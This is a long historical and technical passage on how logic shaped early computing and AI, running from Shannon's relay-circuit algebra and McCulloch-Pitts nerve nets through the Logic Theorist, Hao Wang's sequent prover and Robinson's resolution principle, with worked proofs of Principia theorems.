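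This reply defends mechanism but somewhat weakens the reductionist program. If the laws that govern a brain are like the law that a man squeaks when pinched, then a person may be a machine in Turing's sense without thinking by using rules and symbols. Turing left open whether people think this way. At the end of the paper he suggested that researchers might start with something abstract like chess, or might give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one would teach a child. He did not know which approach was right and recommended trying both.

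## Logic in circuits and in nerve cells

Turing's machine of 1936 existed only on paper. Within seven years, other people had used logic to describe physical systems. Claude Shannon applied it to the switches in telephone exchanges, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts then applied it to the nerve cells in the brain. The mathematics is almost the same in both cases. Shannon drew no conclusions about minds from it, but McCulloch and Pitts thought they had found the basic laws of psychology.

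### Boole's algebra in a telephone exchange

Shannon wrote his 1937 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on circuits made of relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Engineers usually designed such circuits by trial and error. *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (Shannon, 1938), the published version of the thesis, showed that they could use a form of Boole's algebra instead.

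In Shannon's notation, X is 0 when a switch is closed, so that current can pass, and 1 when the switch is open. X + Y means two switches in series, which stop the current if X or Y is open. XY means two switches in parallel, which stop it only if X and Y are both open. "And" and "or" change places if one asks when the current flows, since it gets through a series only if X and Y are both closed. Shannon pointed out that the theorems are the same either way. Most of the rules are those of school algebra, but 1 + 1 = 1, because two open switches in series make an open circuit. X′ stands for a switch that is always in the opposite position to X.

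Here is one of the circuits that Shannon simplified:

W + W′(X + Y) + (X + Z)(S + W′ + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

It needs thirteen contacts, one for each letter. The switch W is in series with everything else, so the rest of the circuit matters only when W is closed. One can therefore write 0 for W and 1 for W′ in everything after the first term. The bracket (S + 1 + Z) then equals 1 and drops out, which leaves:

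W + X + Y + (X + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

Now X and Y are in series with the rest too, so one can write 0 for them inside the brackets. That turns the last part into Z(Z′ + S′V), or ZZ′ + ZS′V. But ZZ′ is 0, because one of two opposite switches is always closed. The result does the same job with six contacts:

W + X + Y + ZS′V

The step ZZ′ = 0 is Boole's law x(1 − x) = 0. In a relay circuit, it means that a switch and its opposite, wired in parallel, always let the current through.

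Shannon then designed a combination lock with an alarm, and a circuit that adds binary numbers. In each column the adder takes two digits and a carry. The sum digit is 1 if exactly one or all three of these are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. He also proved that some functions need a great many contacts if the circuit uses only series and parallel connections. The function that needs the most is the one for a light that any of several switches can turn on or off. With ten switches it takes 1,534 contacts, though Shannon found a different kind of layout that takes only 36.

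Thinking about wiring led Shannon to assert, without a general proof, that relays can carry out any operation that one can describe completely in finitely many steps using words such as "if", "or" and "and". Turing had made a similar claim for his machines by analysing how a clerk calculates.

### Nerve cells as logical units

McCulloch had studied philosophy and psychology before medicine. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, traces his part of the theory to 1923, when he began looking for the smallest possible mental event, which he called a "psychon". A psychon would either happen or not. It would happen only if its cause had happened, and so would imply something about the past. Around 1929 McCulloch realised that the impulse of a nerve cell fits this description. Pitts, who was twenty-five years younger, later helped him turn the idea into a theory.

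A nerve cell sends impulses along a fibre, and the endings of the fibre meet other cells at junctions called synapses. Excitatory endings push the next cell towards firing, and inhibitory endings hold it back. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, made five assumptions:

1. A cell either fires or does not, with nothing in between.
2. A cell fires only if a fixed number of its excitatory endings are active at almost the same moment. This number, the threshold, does not depend on which endings they are or on what the cell did earlier.
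3. The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse, a little over half a millisecond.
4. Activity at any inhibitory ending prevents the cell from firing at that moment.
5. The connections never change.

Time then advances in equal steps, each as long as one synaptic delay. Let e be the number of excitatory endings on a cell that belong to cells which fired one step earlier, let i be the same count for inhibitory endings, and let h be the threshold. The rule, in the wording that the American logician Stephen Kleene later gave it, is:

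the cell fires at time t if and only if e(t − 1) ≥ h and i(t − 1) = 0

This is enough to build logical units from two input cells, A and B.

| Unit | Ending from A | Ending from B | Threshold | Fires one step after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | excitatory | excitatory | 2 | both fire |
| or | excitatory | excitatory | 1 | at least one fires |
| A and not B | excitatory | inhibitory | 1 | A fires and B does not |

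"Not" appears in the table only in combination with something else. An inhibitory ending can stop a cell from firing but cannot make it fire, so a unit for plain "not B" needs a second input that is always on. If A is always on, the last row of the table becomes "not B".

No single unit can compute "exclusive or", which means A or B but not both. Such a unit would have to fire when A fires alone, so A's endings would have to reach the threshold unaided and none of them could inhibit. The same would be true of B's endings, so the unit would also fire when A and B fire together. Two layers of units can compute it. In the first layer, one unit computes "A and not B" and another computes "B and not A". An "or" unit in the second layer combines their signals and gives the result two steps after the inputs.

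| A | B | A and not B | B and not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer chooses every connection and threshold in a net like this, unlike in the trained networks of later decades.

### What McCulloch and Pitts proved

Their clearest results concern nets without loops, in which no chain of cells leads back to its starting point. For any cell in such a net, one can write a formula for exactly when it fires, using only "and", "or", "and not" and delays. One starts with the rule for that cell and repeatedly replaces each non-input cell in it with that cell's rule, until only input cells remain. The process must end because the net has no loops. Conversely, for any formula of this kind, one can build a net containing a cell that fires exactly when the formula is true.

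The formula must be false when all its parts are false, since no cell fires in a net without loops if nothing stimulates it. So no cell in such a net can fire for "A implies B", which is true when A and B are both false, or for a theorem of the propositional calculus, which is true in every case. Kleene got round this by letting a cell's failure to fire count as the signal. For example, "A implies B" is true exactly when the cell for "A and not B" does not fire.

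McCulloch and Pitts illustrated the method with an illusion. If a cold object touches your skin for a moment, you feel heat, but if it stays there, you feel only cold. They supposed that the cell for the sensation of heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The cell for the sensation of cold fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They then designed a net of a few cells that behaves this way.

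Loops let a net respond to events from any time in the past. Suppose a cell M has a threshold of 1 and receives excitatory endings from itself and from another cell, N. Once N fires, M keeps firing forever, so M's firing shows that N fired at some earlier time. McCulloch and Pitts used such a loop to imitate learning, even though their fifth assumption rules out any change in the connections. Once a bell and food have occurred together, the loop starts firing, and from then on the bell alone triggers the response.

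McCulloch and Pitts described the behaviour of nets with loops in three further theorems, but admitted that they had argued for them "very sketchily" for lack of space. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, found this part of their paper obscure. He constructed a small net that seemed to be a counterexample to one of the formulas, gave up deciphering the rest, and worked out the theory from the beginning.

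Kleene saw that the starting state of a net matters. If M had been firing since the beginning of time, you could learn nothing about N from M's activity. He gave the example of robots built for the "Tuvian Navy" to abandon ship when they have smelled no rat for three hours and then sight land. They jump overboard moments after someone switches them on in harbour, because their nets start in the same state they would be in after three hours without the smell of a rat.

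Kleene's main result is that nets can recognise exactly the patterns he called regular events. These are the patterns one can build from finite sequences of firings by three operations: choosing between patterns, putting one after another, and repeating one any number of times. A net can register whether A has fired an even number of times. It cannot register whether A has fired exactly as often as B, because this requires counting without limit, and a net of n cells has only 2ⁿ possible states. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, cite the nets as one of the earliest definitions of the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and note that such machines can do less than Turing machines.

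McCulloch and Pitts remarked that a nerve net with an external tape, and the means to read and move it, can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. They called this easy to show and gave no proof. They also said that nets without a tape can compute only some of the same numbers. The common claim that they proved nerve nets equivalent to Turing machines is therefore wrong.

### From nets to minds

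McCulloch and Pitts thought their theory of nerve nets also applied to the mind. They held that every idea and sensation consists of activity in the net, and that the smallest unit of this activity, the psychon, is the firing of a single cell. They treated each firing as a proposition that the cell's usual stimulus has occurred. Since the relations between firings are those of "and", "or" and "not", they concluded that the fundamental relations in psychology are "those of two-valued logic".

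McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that when an "or" unit fires, you cannot tell which of its inputs fired, so the present state of a net does not determine its past. They thought this explained why eyewitnesses contradict each other. They also thought psychiatrists could now understand mental illness in terms of neurophysiology, without a "ghostly" mind.

The argument is weak where it treats a neuron's firing as a proposition. Relays in a telephone exchange obey the same calculus, but nobody thinks the exchange has ideas. Claiming that a firing is about something, and not merely caused by it, requires a theory of meaning, which the 1943 paper does not contain. Even if firings do express propositions, it does not follow that people think logically. The net for the illusion obeys the propositional calculus while producing a feeling of heat from a cold object, and one could just as easily build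 a net that always commits a fallacy. McCulloch and Pitts offered a logic of the machinery, and a person with such machinery might reason well or badly.

### What real nerve cells do

Physiology supported McCulloch and Pitts's assumption that a nerve cell either fires or does not, but not their assumption that all cells operate in synchronized time steps. They also knew that thresholds vary continuously with chemical and electrical conditions, but argued that such details make no difference. They proved, for instance, that if inhibition only raises a cell's threshold instead of blocking the cell completely, another net gives the same results, though perhaps not at the same time. They did not regard this formal equivalence as a factual explanation of learning or of changes in sensitivity.

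Kleene thought the model showed only that the nervous system "could be this way". He pointed out that the theory allows no errors, and that an organism is unlikely to represent anything important by a single cell. He also noted that the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, a continuous quantity, controls breathing most of the time. At a symposium in California in 1948, the neurophysiologist Karl Lashley objected that real nerve cells are not inactive until stimulated, because the brain is always active. His colleague Ralph Gerard argued that chemical influences spreading through the brain might matter as much as the impulses.

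In 1959 McCulloch and Pitts, working with Lettvin and Maturana, found something rather different from McCulloch and Pitts's early theory. For *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin et al., 1959), they recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while moving small objects in front of its eye. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light, but this team also tried things that matter to a frog, which will starve surrounded by food that does not move.

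They found four main kinds of fibre. One kind responds to sharp edges, another to the curved outline of a small dark object, a third to moving edges and a fourth to dimming. The fibres that respond to curved outlines were the most surprising. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, these fibres did not respond. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when it was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

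In the frog, the retina does much of the interpreting before any signal reaches the brain, whereas on a simple reading of the 1943 theory the eye would report points of light and the brain would combine the reports by logic. The fibres' firing also varies by degree, unlike a proposition, which is either true or false. Fibres that respond to curvature fire more when the outline is more curved, and a few others fire faster the darker it gets. The 1943 theory's logical calculus could express these rates as so many impulses in so many steps, but this would be a clumsy way to describe a quantity.

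The frog study is less damaging to McCulloch than it may seem. The 1943 theory did not specify which logical operations occur where, and the frog paper does not mention it. McCulloch and his colleagues did give up, at least for frogs, his 1947 proposal with Pitts about how a brain recognises the same shape at different sizes, but they excused it on the ground that frogs lack that kind of recognition. McCulloch's old idea that a firing stands for a proposition about its stimulus suits a bug perceiver quite well. The group also expected to break each operation down into simpler ones that cells deeper in the retina perform. *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, tried to connect the operations with the shapes of the retinal cells, but called the account "a program rather than a solution".

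The frog experiments do undermine the hope of learning how a brain works from logic alone. The 1943 theorems show that for any behaviour of a certain class, some net can produce it. But they also show that indefinitely many different nets can produce the same behaviour, so researchers have to examine the animal to find out which one it has.

### Cybernetics and the mechanised human

From 1946 to 1953 McCulloch chaired a series of conferences in New York that brought mathematicians and engineers together with physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists. The mathematician Norbert Wiener called their subject cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between its present state and a goal, as a thermostat does. McCulloch and Pitts had described nets with this property in 1943 and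 called their behaviour purposive.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that the cyberneticians mechanised the human, rather than humanising machines by crediting them with purposes and memories. Seager (2011), reviewing Dupuy's book in *On the Origins of Cognitive Science*, explains that Dupuy sees two aims in cybernetics, to extend physics to every domain and to give a mechanical account of people. On this reading, the cyberneticians treated psychology as territory to conquer and introduced the idea of mental processes that belong to no one. Dupuy writes that cybernetics came close to "announcing the dehumanization of man", and wishes the cyberneticians had been aware of this.

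The 1943 paper supports Dupuy on the main point, since McCulloch and Pitts describe a person's sensations in the notation of *Principia* and add nothing human to the machinery. But they also treat the firing of a cell as a proposition, and stating propositions is something people do. Dupuy himself recounts that in 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby disconcerted the group with a machine that regained its balance by changing its own connections at random. The others found it hard to believe that anything so mindless could seem purposeful, which suggests that they expected a thinking machine to have something like thought inside it. "Dehumanization" is also a stronger charge than "mechanisation", because explaining how someone comes to feel cold does not imply that they do not feel it.

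In *Modelizando a cognição*, Vilalta accepts much of Dupuy's account but objects that it leaves out Shannon's later theory of information, which deals with communication between systems, whether brains or machines. Vilalta thinks this theory was decisive for both cognitive science and AI. The objection is historically fair, but it hardly weakens Dupuy's thesis, because treating what people say to each other as signals on a channel is another way of mechanising them.

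### How much the computer owes to logic

Historians also disagree about whether logic helped to produce the electronic computer. O'Regan (2012), in *A Brief History of Computing*, gives the usual view that Shannon's thesis laid the foundation for digital circuits and that its central idea underlies all electronic digital computers. He adds that Victor Shestakov proposed a similar theory in Moscow at about the same time, though it was not published until 1941.

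Bullynck (2019), in *Switching the engineer's mind-set to boolean*, regards the story that Shannon's work started a revolution as folklore. The work was not an isolated result, engineers were slow to adopt it, and at first they could use it in only a few situations, alongside other techniques and practical know-how. Boolean algebra became widely useful only after engineers created standard situations to which it applied. The ENIAC, the large electronic computer finished in Pennsylvania in 1945, is consistent with this account because it counted in tens rather than in the two values of logic.

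The case for logic is stronger for the overall design of computers than for their circuits. In his 1945 report on the ENIAC's planned successor, von Neumann described a machine that would store its program in the same memory as its data, and he specified its parts as idealised nerve cells borrowed from McCulloch and Pitts. Abraham notes that historians have called McCulloch and Pitts's paper integral to the design of digital computers. That is probably too strong, because von Neumann could have described the same machine in another notation, and engineers still had to invent the hardware.

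Aspray (1985), in *Scientific Conceptualization of Information*, observes that scholars have tended to equate the history of information processing with the history of computing machinery. Much of the disagreement comes from this tendency. Early engineers could build fast electronic calculators with little help from logicians, but the idea of a universal machine came from Turing's 1936 paper, before anyone had built one.

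## The Logic Theorist and proof as search

In August 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire studying "artificial intelligence", McCarthy's name for the subject. Minsky had built a machine that imitated learning in nerve nets. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it".

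This conjecture is broader than the reductionist program. A machine could simulate intelligence without working the way people do, and the proposers wanted to study networks of artificial nerve cells as well as symbols. They came closest to the reductionist program when they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by "rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture". They admitted that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out an example.

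The conjecture also goes beyond anything Turing had proved. The task of determining which machines ever print a 0 can be described precisely, but no machine can do it, so the conjecture can be true only if intelligence never requires such a task. This is plausible, since there is no sign that people can do it either.

Newell and Simon brought a program called the Logic Theorist to Dartmouth in 1956. It searched for proofs in the propositional calculus of *Principia*. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) describes how they, working with Shaw at the RAND Corporation, began with chess, turned to geometry in October 1955, and then chose logic because it did not require them to simulate diagrams. Edward Feigenbaum, one of Simon's students, remembered him walking into class in January 1956 and announcing it with the words, "Over Christmas Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine."

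### Working backward from the goal

The program starts with five axioms and whatever theorems come earlier in *Principia*. It may substitute formulas for letters and use modus ponens, which Newell, Shaw and Simon called detachment. *Principia* defines p → q as an abbreviation for ¬p ∨ q, where ¬ means "not", so the program may exchange one for the other.

These rules allow an enormous number of steps, nearly all of them useless for proving any particular theorem. The Logic Theorist therefore starts with the formula it has to prove, the goal, and searches its list for a formula from which the goal would follow.

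The Logic Theorist tries substitution first. It compares the goal with a theorem on the list, starting from the main connective and working down through the parts. Where the theorem has a variable, the program fills in whatever stands at that place in the goal. Suppose the goal is theorem 2.01, (p → ¬p) → ¬p, and the theorem on the list is the axiom (A ∨ A) → A. The right-hand sides match if A is ¬p, which turns the axiom into (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. This is the goal, because p → ¬p is defined as ¬p ∨ ¬p.

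If no substitution works, the program tries detachment. To prove B, it looks for a theorem that becomes A → B after substitution. It then has to prove A as a subproblem.

Chaining applies when the goal has the form A → C. In forward chaining, the program finds a theorem A → B and takes B → C as the subproblem. In backward chaining, it finds a theorem B → C and takes A → B as the subproblem. For example, forward chaining can prove theorem 2.08, p → p. An earlier theorem is p → (p ∨ p), and the remaining subproblem, (p ∨ p) → p, is an axiom.

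The program immediately tries substitution on each new subproblem. If that fails, it adds the subproblem to a list. When it has finished with the current goal, it takes a subproblem from the list and applies all its methods to it. The list can grow quickly. A proof of the fifty-second theorem can use 56 axioms and earlier theorems. If each supplied one subproblem by detachment and one by each of the two kinds of chaining, there would be 168 subproblems after one round and about 28,000 after two.

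Before attempting a full match, the program applies a similarity test. It counts the levels, the different letters and the places for letters on each side of the two formulas, and skips the theorem if the counts differ. This avoids a lot of fruitless matching, but it can also discard a theorem that would have worked. For example, the goal ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p is a case of ¬B → ¬A, but the test rejects the match because ¬(p ∨ q) has two places for letters and ¬B has only one.

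That goal is theorem 2.45, which says that if "p or q" is false, then p is false. Many of the theorems on the list don't help prove it. The right-hand side of the axiom (A ∨ A) → A is a single letter, so the axiom matches any goal, and detachment replaces the goal with a subproblem twice as long. Other matches can produce a subproblem such as ¬p, which is not a theorem, and the program cannot detect that trying to prove it is futile.

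Theorem 2.16 is the useful one. It says that (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A), and its right-hand side matches the goal if A is p and B is p ∨ q. Detachment leaves the subproblem p → (p ∨ q), which is theorem 2.2 with different letters. Written from the beginning to the end, the reverse of the order in which the program found it, the proof is:

1. A → (A ∨ B) (theorem 2.2)
2. p → (p ∨ q) (from line 1, putting p for A and q for B)
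3. (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A) (theorem 2.16)
4. (p → (p ∨ q)) → (¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p) (from line 3, putting p for A and p ∨ q for B)
5. ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p (detachment from lines 4 and 2)

The Logic Theorist took about 12 minutes to find it.

### The British Museum procedure

Newell, Shaw and Simon compared their program with a procedure that works forward from the axioms without using the goal as a guide. It lists every theorem with a one-step proof, then every theorem that follows from those in one more step, and so on until the goal appears. They called it the British Museum algorithm, because it seemed to them about as sensible as putting monkeys at typewriters to reproduce the books in the British Museum. It would eventually find a proof of any theorem, but they estimated that it would need thousands of years to reach theorem 2.45.

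The Logic Theorist gives up the certainty of finding a proof in return for speed. It uses heuristics, methods that often find a solution quickly but do not guarantee one. Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that people solve hard problems in much the same way. The program became their first model of human problem solving and led to a more general one, the General Problem Solver.

Checking the four combinations of true and false for p and q is a much quicker way to establish theorem 2.45. Newell, Shaw and Simon rejected this truth-table method because it does not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense, a chain of steps from axioms.

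### What the program proved

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1957) reported their main results in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*. They ran the program on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer and gave it the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia* in order. For each theorem, it could use all the earlier ones, whether or not it had proved them.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems it was given from *Principia Mathematica*. Substitution alone was enough for 17 of the proofs, and the other 21 also required detachment or chaining. In almost half its successes, then, the program only had to recognise that a formula could be obtained from an earlier one by substitution, which is a smaller achievement than the total suggests.

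Most of the 14 failures happened because the program ran out of time or memory. Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that its methods could never prove theorem 2.13, p ∨ ¬¬¬p, and believed the same of one other theorem. The proof of 2.13 in *Principia* uses detachment twice in a row, the second time on an implication that the first has just produced. The Logic Theorist could detach only from formulas already on its list.

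Outside this test, the program found a proof of theorem 2.85 that was shorter and more direct than the one in *Principia*. Simon sent it to Russell, who was delighted. Newell, Shaw and Simon submitted a note about it to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it, and a working paper of January 1958 lists "L. T." as the first author. One story is that the editors refused to publish a proof by a program, and another is that they thought a new proof of an elementary theorem was not worth publishing. Pratt (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, looked for the source of the second story but could not confirm it. He grants that the note's historical importance is, in hindsight, an argument for accepting it, but thinks the case was unclear at the time. Logicians probably had little interest in the theorem, which anyone can verify by checking the cases where p is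 true and where p is false.

### Running the old code

The program that proved 38 theorems was a second version. Newell and Simon (1956), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, had published an earlier one in a notation for an imaginary computer. Simon's wife, children and graduate students carried out its instructions by hand, and until recently nobody had run it on a machine. Moews and Shrager wrote a program to simulate the imaginary computer, typed in the published code and tried the same 52 theorems. They also ran a teaching version from Stefferud's *The Logic Theory Machine* (1963).

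| Version | Correct proofs out of 52 |
|---|---|
| 1956, simulated by hand at the time | 40 |
| 1957, run on the JOHNNIAC | 38 |
| 1963, for teaching | 33, plus 2 doubtful |

Moews had to repair the 1956 code before it would work, so these figures do not show that the program got worse. The published routine sometimes tried to replace a letter with a formula containing that letter, and then repeated the replacement forever. He also rewrote parts of the chaining method. The repaired version did not have the JOHNNIAC's limits on time and memory, but it stopped starting new subproblems after fifty attempts at substitution. The result of 40 is therefore a fair measure of the methods Newell and Simon described, but not of the code as they printed it. They had expected a higher number, because their hand simulations had suggested that the program would prove the whole chapter.

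One of the doubtful proofs from 1963 is of theorem 2.13, the one beyond the Logic Theorist's methods. Stefferud's program proved it using a faulty chaining rule. If q and r are joined by some connective, and r → s, the rule joins q and s by the same connective. This is correct for "or", the connective in theorem 2.13, but wrong for "if and only if", because when q and r are false and s is true, q and r have the same truth value but q and s do not.

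Surprisingly, the reconstruction showed that the 1956 program could not print its proofs. It could find the steps and report that a proof existed, but it could not put the steps together, so Moews had to add that ability. In a 1957 review, the logician Andrzej Ehrenfeucht had complained that the paper lacked precise definitions and was a kind of "hieroglyphic writing". The reconstruction partly supports him, since the code uses some instructions that the paper never defines. But it also shows that Newell and Simon had specified the search well enough for Moews to get it running seventy years later.

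### Wang's three seconds

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote three programs at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York. The first handled the propositional calculus, and Wang (1960) compares it with the Logic Theorist in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*.

| | Logic Theorist, on the JOHNNIAC | Wang's program, on an IBM 704 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2.45 | proved in 12 minutes | proved in about 3 seconds |
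| Theorem 2.31 | gave up after 23 minutes | proved in about 6 seconds |
| First 52 theorems | proved 38 | proved all in under 5 minutes |

Different computers may account for some of the gap between Wang's times and the Logic Theorist's, but Wang's times also include reading cards and printing. The computing for theorem 2.45 took less than a quarter of a second. Wang's program proved all of the roughly 220 axioms, definitions and theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in 37 minutes, of which less than three were spent computing.

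Wang used a form of logic that Herbrand and Gentzen had developed in the 1930s. Each line, or sequent, has a list of formulas on either side of an arrow:

A, B ⇒ C, D

This means that if everything on the left is true, then at least one thing on the right is true. The program finds the leftmost connective in the line and removes it, using one rule if the connective is on the left of the arrow and another if it is on the right. To remove a "not", it moves the rest of the formula to the other side. It replaces an "or" on the right with a comma. If there is an "or" on the left, the program splits the line into two, and both have to hold. Once only letters remain, the line is valid exactly when some letter occurs on both sides. Here is theorem 2.45, with its main "implies" already turned into the arrow:

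¬(p ∨ q) ⇒ ¬p

1. ⇒ ¬p, p ∨ q (moving p ∨ q to the right)
2. p ⇒ p ∨ q (moving p to the left)
3. p ⇒ p, q (replacing "or" with a comma)

The letter p is on both sides, so the theorem holds.

This proof uses no axioms or earlier theorems, and it involves no search because there is only one step to take at each stage. In the Logic Theorist, detachment (modus ponens) can introduce a formula A that is unrelated to the goal. Wang's rules don't use it, and every line contains only parts of the goal, so the process must end. If it ends in a line of letters that is not valid, such as p ⇒ q, the program has found a counterexample, in this case p true and q false. The Logic Theorist could not show that a formula was not a theorem.

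Wang's method also becomes very slow on some formulas. One of his test cases contains "if and only if" thirteen times, and since each occurrence splits the line in two, the full proof has about 16,000 lines. The formula has three different letters, so its truth table has only eight rows.

Wang's second program was meant to choose theorems worth proving. It built about 14,000 formulas an hour and used a few simple tests to discard trivial ones, but it kept so many that Wang did not attempt to analyse the results. His third program extended the sequent method to formulas with "all", "some" and "equals". In about an hour it proved roughly 85 per cent of the more than 150 theorems in the next five chapters of *Principia*. This was easier than it sounds because, as Wang was surprised to find, every one of these theorems belongs to a small, decidable part of first-order logic.

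*Principia*'s logic was therefore a poor test of whether a machine could do difficult mathematics. Wang's work was still a major advance, and *Hao Wang on the formalisation of mathematics* (2023) credits him with "the first truly powerful automatic theorem prover".

### What the quarrel was about

Wang thought his results showed a basic fault in the approach of Newell, Shaw and Simon. He wrote that there is no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that they had failed to kill it even with the knife. He argued mainly that they had made heuristics look good by comparing them with a "particularly inefficient algorithm", the British Museum procedure. He would also have preferred the word "strategy" to "heuristic", which suggests an art of discovery but often means only a partial method with no guarantee.

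Newell later gave his side in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), warning readers that he is a partisan. He accepts that Wang's program performed much better. The defence, he recalls, was that the research was about how people would solve such problems, not the best way to analyse them. Pratt takes the same view. A relevant criticism, according to Pratt, would deny that people reason heuristically or argue that their heuristics are unlike the Logic Theorist's, and Wang's timings are not evidence for either claim.

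This is a good defence of the program as psychology, but it does not justify the comparison with the British Museum algorithm. Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, thinks that Wang missed the designers' aim, but that they invited his criticism by giving the impression that the only alternative to heuristics was absurd. He points out that Post had already shown in 1921 how to convert a truth table into a proof from *Principia*'s axioms, which answers the designers' objection that truth tables do not produce proofs of the right kind.

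Newell, Shaw and Simon also had aims beyond psychology. In 1957 they said they had devised the program to learn "how it is possible to solve difficult problems" such as discovering scientific laws, playing chess or understanding English prose. Nobody had an efficient algorithm for any of these, so the case for heuristics was much stronger there than in the propositional calculus. Wang allowed for such cases, advising that discussion of partial strategies be put off until one reached a subject with no efficient general algorithm, such as number theory or first-order logic as a whole.

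Wang did not aim to make machines imitate mathematicians. He expected that they could not do so entirely in advanced mathematics, but thought their ability to work through detail might let them find results by routes people would not take. He called this "buying originality with plodding". If he was right, a machine could prove important theorems without showing how people prove them.

### A rule made for machines

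Church and Turing had shown that no procedure can decide every formula of first-order logic. But a program can still find a proof whenever one exists, though it may run forever on a formula that is not a theorem. Several logicians tried to write such programs around 1960, using a theorem from Herbrand's 1930 thesis. To prove a conclusion, one adds its denial to the premises and looks for a contradiction. Herbrand had shown that if there is a contradiction, it appears in some finite collection of particular cases, where propositional calculus can detect it.

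The difficulty was finding the right cases. Paul Gilmore's program of 1960 generated them blindly and could prove only very simple theorems. Davis and Putnam devised a faster test for contradictions, but a program using it still generated too many useless cases. The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz saw that a program could wait to put in a particular case until doing so would make one formula the exact denial of another.

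Robinson (1965), in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle*, combined these ideas in a single rule. He wrote all the premises as clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must be true. In its simplest form, the rule, called resolution, is this:

from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C, infer B ∨ C

If A is false, B must be true, and if A is true, C must be true. Detachment and chaining are both special cases of resolution. Since p → q is the clause ¬p ∨ q, resolving it with p gives q, and resolving it with ¬q ∨ r gives ¬p ∨ r, which is p → r.

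A resolution proof of theorem 2.45 starts by assuming that the theorem is false, which makes ¬(p ∨ q) and p both true. The formula ¬(p ∨ q) gives two clauses, ¬p and ¬q. Resolving ¬p with p then completes the proof in one step, because it leaves a clause with no alternatives, which cannot be true.

Formulas about individuals also require unification, a procedure that finds the most general way to make two expressions identical. The 1956 Logic Theorist needed a similar procedure to match two formulas that both contained replaceable letters, and Moews and Shrager trace the program's endless loop to its lack of one.

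Robinson's own example comes from algebra. Take a system with an associative multiplication, in which the equations xa = b and ay = b always have solutions for x and y. The task is to prove that there is a right identity, an element e such that be = b for every b. Write Q(x, y, z) for "x times y is z". One of the clauses for associativity is

¬Q(x, y, u) ∨ ¬Q(y, z, v) ∨ ¬Q(x, v, w) ∨ Q(u, z, w)

Let g(a, b) be the solution of xa = b. Then another clause is simply

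Q(g(a, b), a, b)

Unification makes the first and third alternatives of the long clause into denials of this one, by putting g(a, b) for x, a for y and v, and b for u and w. Resolution removes them both and leaves

¬Q(a, z, a) ∨ Q(b, z, b)

In words, if multiplying by z on the right leaves any one element unchanged, it leaves every element unchanged. A person would prove this by writing b as ga and computing bz = (ga)z = g(az) = ga = b. Two more resolutions complete the proof. Denying the conclusion means assuming that every z changes some element, so by the new clause every z changes every element. But ay = a has a solution, which leaves a unchanged.

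For another pair of clauses, Robinson calculated that a program working through the particular cases level by level would have to generate about 10²⁵⁶ of them before reaching the contradiction, which resolution finds in one step. In 1963 he had described choosing the right cases as "the really 'creative' part" of constructing a proof and left it to the mathematician using his program, but two years later unification made these choices automatically.

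Logicians traditionally kept each step of a proof small enough for a person to grasp at once. Robinson dropped this requirement for his resolution rule, because a computer does not need it, and called the rule "machine-oriented, rather than human-oriented". He proved that resolution is complete for first-order logic, which means that repeated use of this one rule will uncover any contradiction in a set of clauses. This reduced proof to rules more fully than *Principia* had, but Robinson did not offer it as an account of how people reason.

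Programs that used resolution still had to search. Robinson warned that resolving every pair of clauses would be very inefficient, and Davis reports that programs could easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof. Newell recalls that by 1965 it was clear that the main AI programs all relied on heuristic search. Theorem provers also needed rules for choosing what to try next. Larry Wos and two colleagues published one of the earliest, the "set of support" strategy, in 1965. It requires each step to use a clause from a chosen set or one derived from it. The set is usually the denial of the conclusion, so the program works backward from the goal, as the Logic Theorist had.

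## Computer programs as theories of human thinking

Robinson accepted machine reasoning in steps that no person would take, but Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted their program to reason as people do. In 1958 they presented the Logic Theorist to psychologists as an explanation of how people solve problems, so observations of people could now count against the reductionist program. Boole and Hilbert had both described their rules as rules of human thinking, but neither had predicted what anyone would do.

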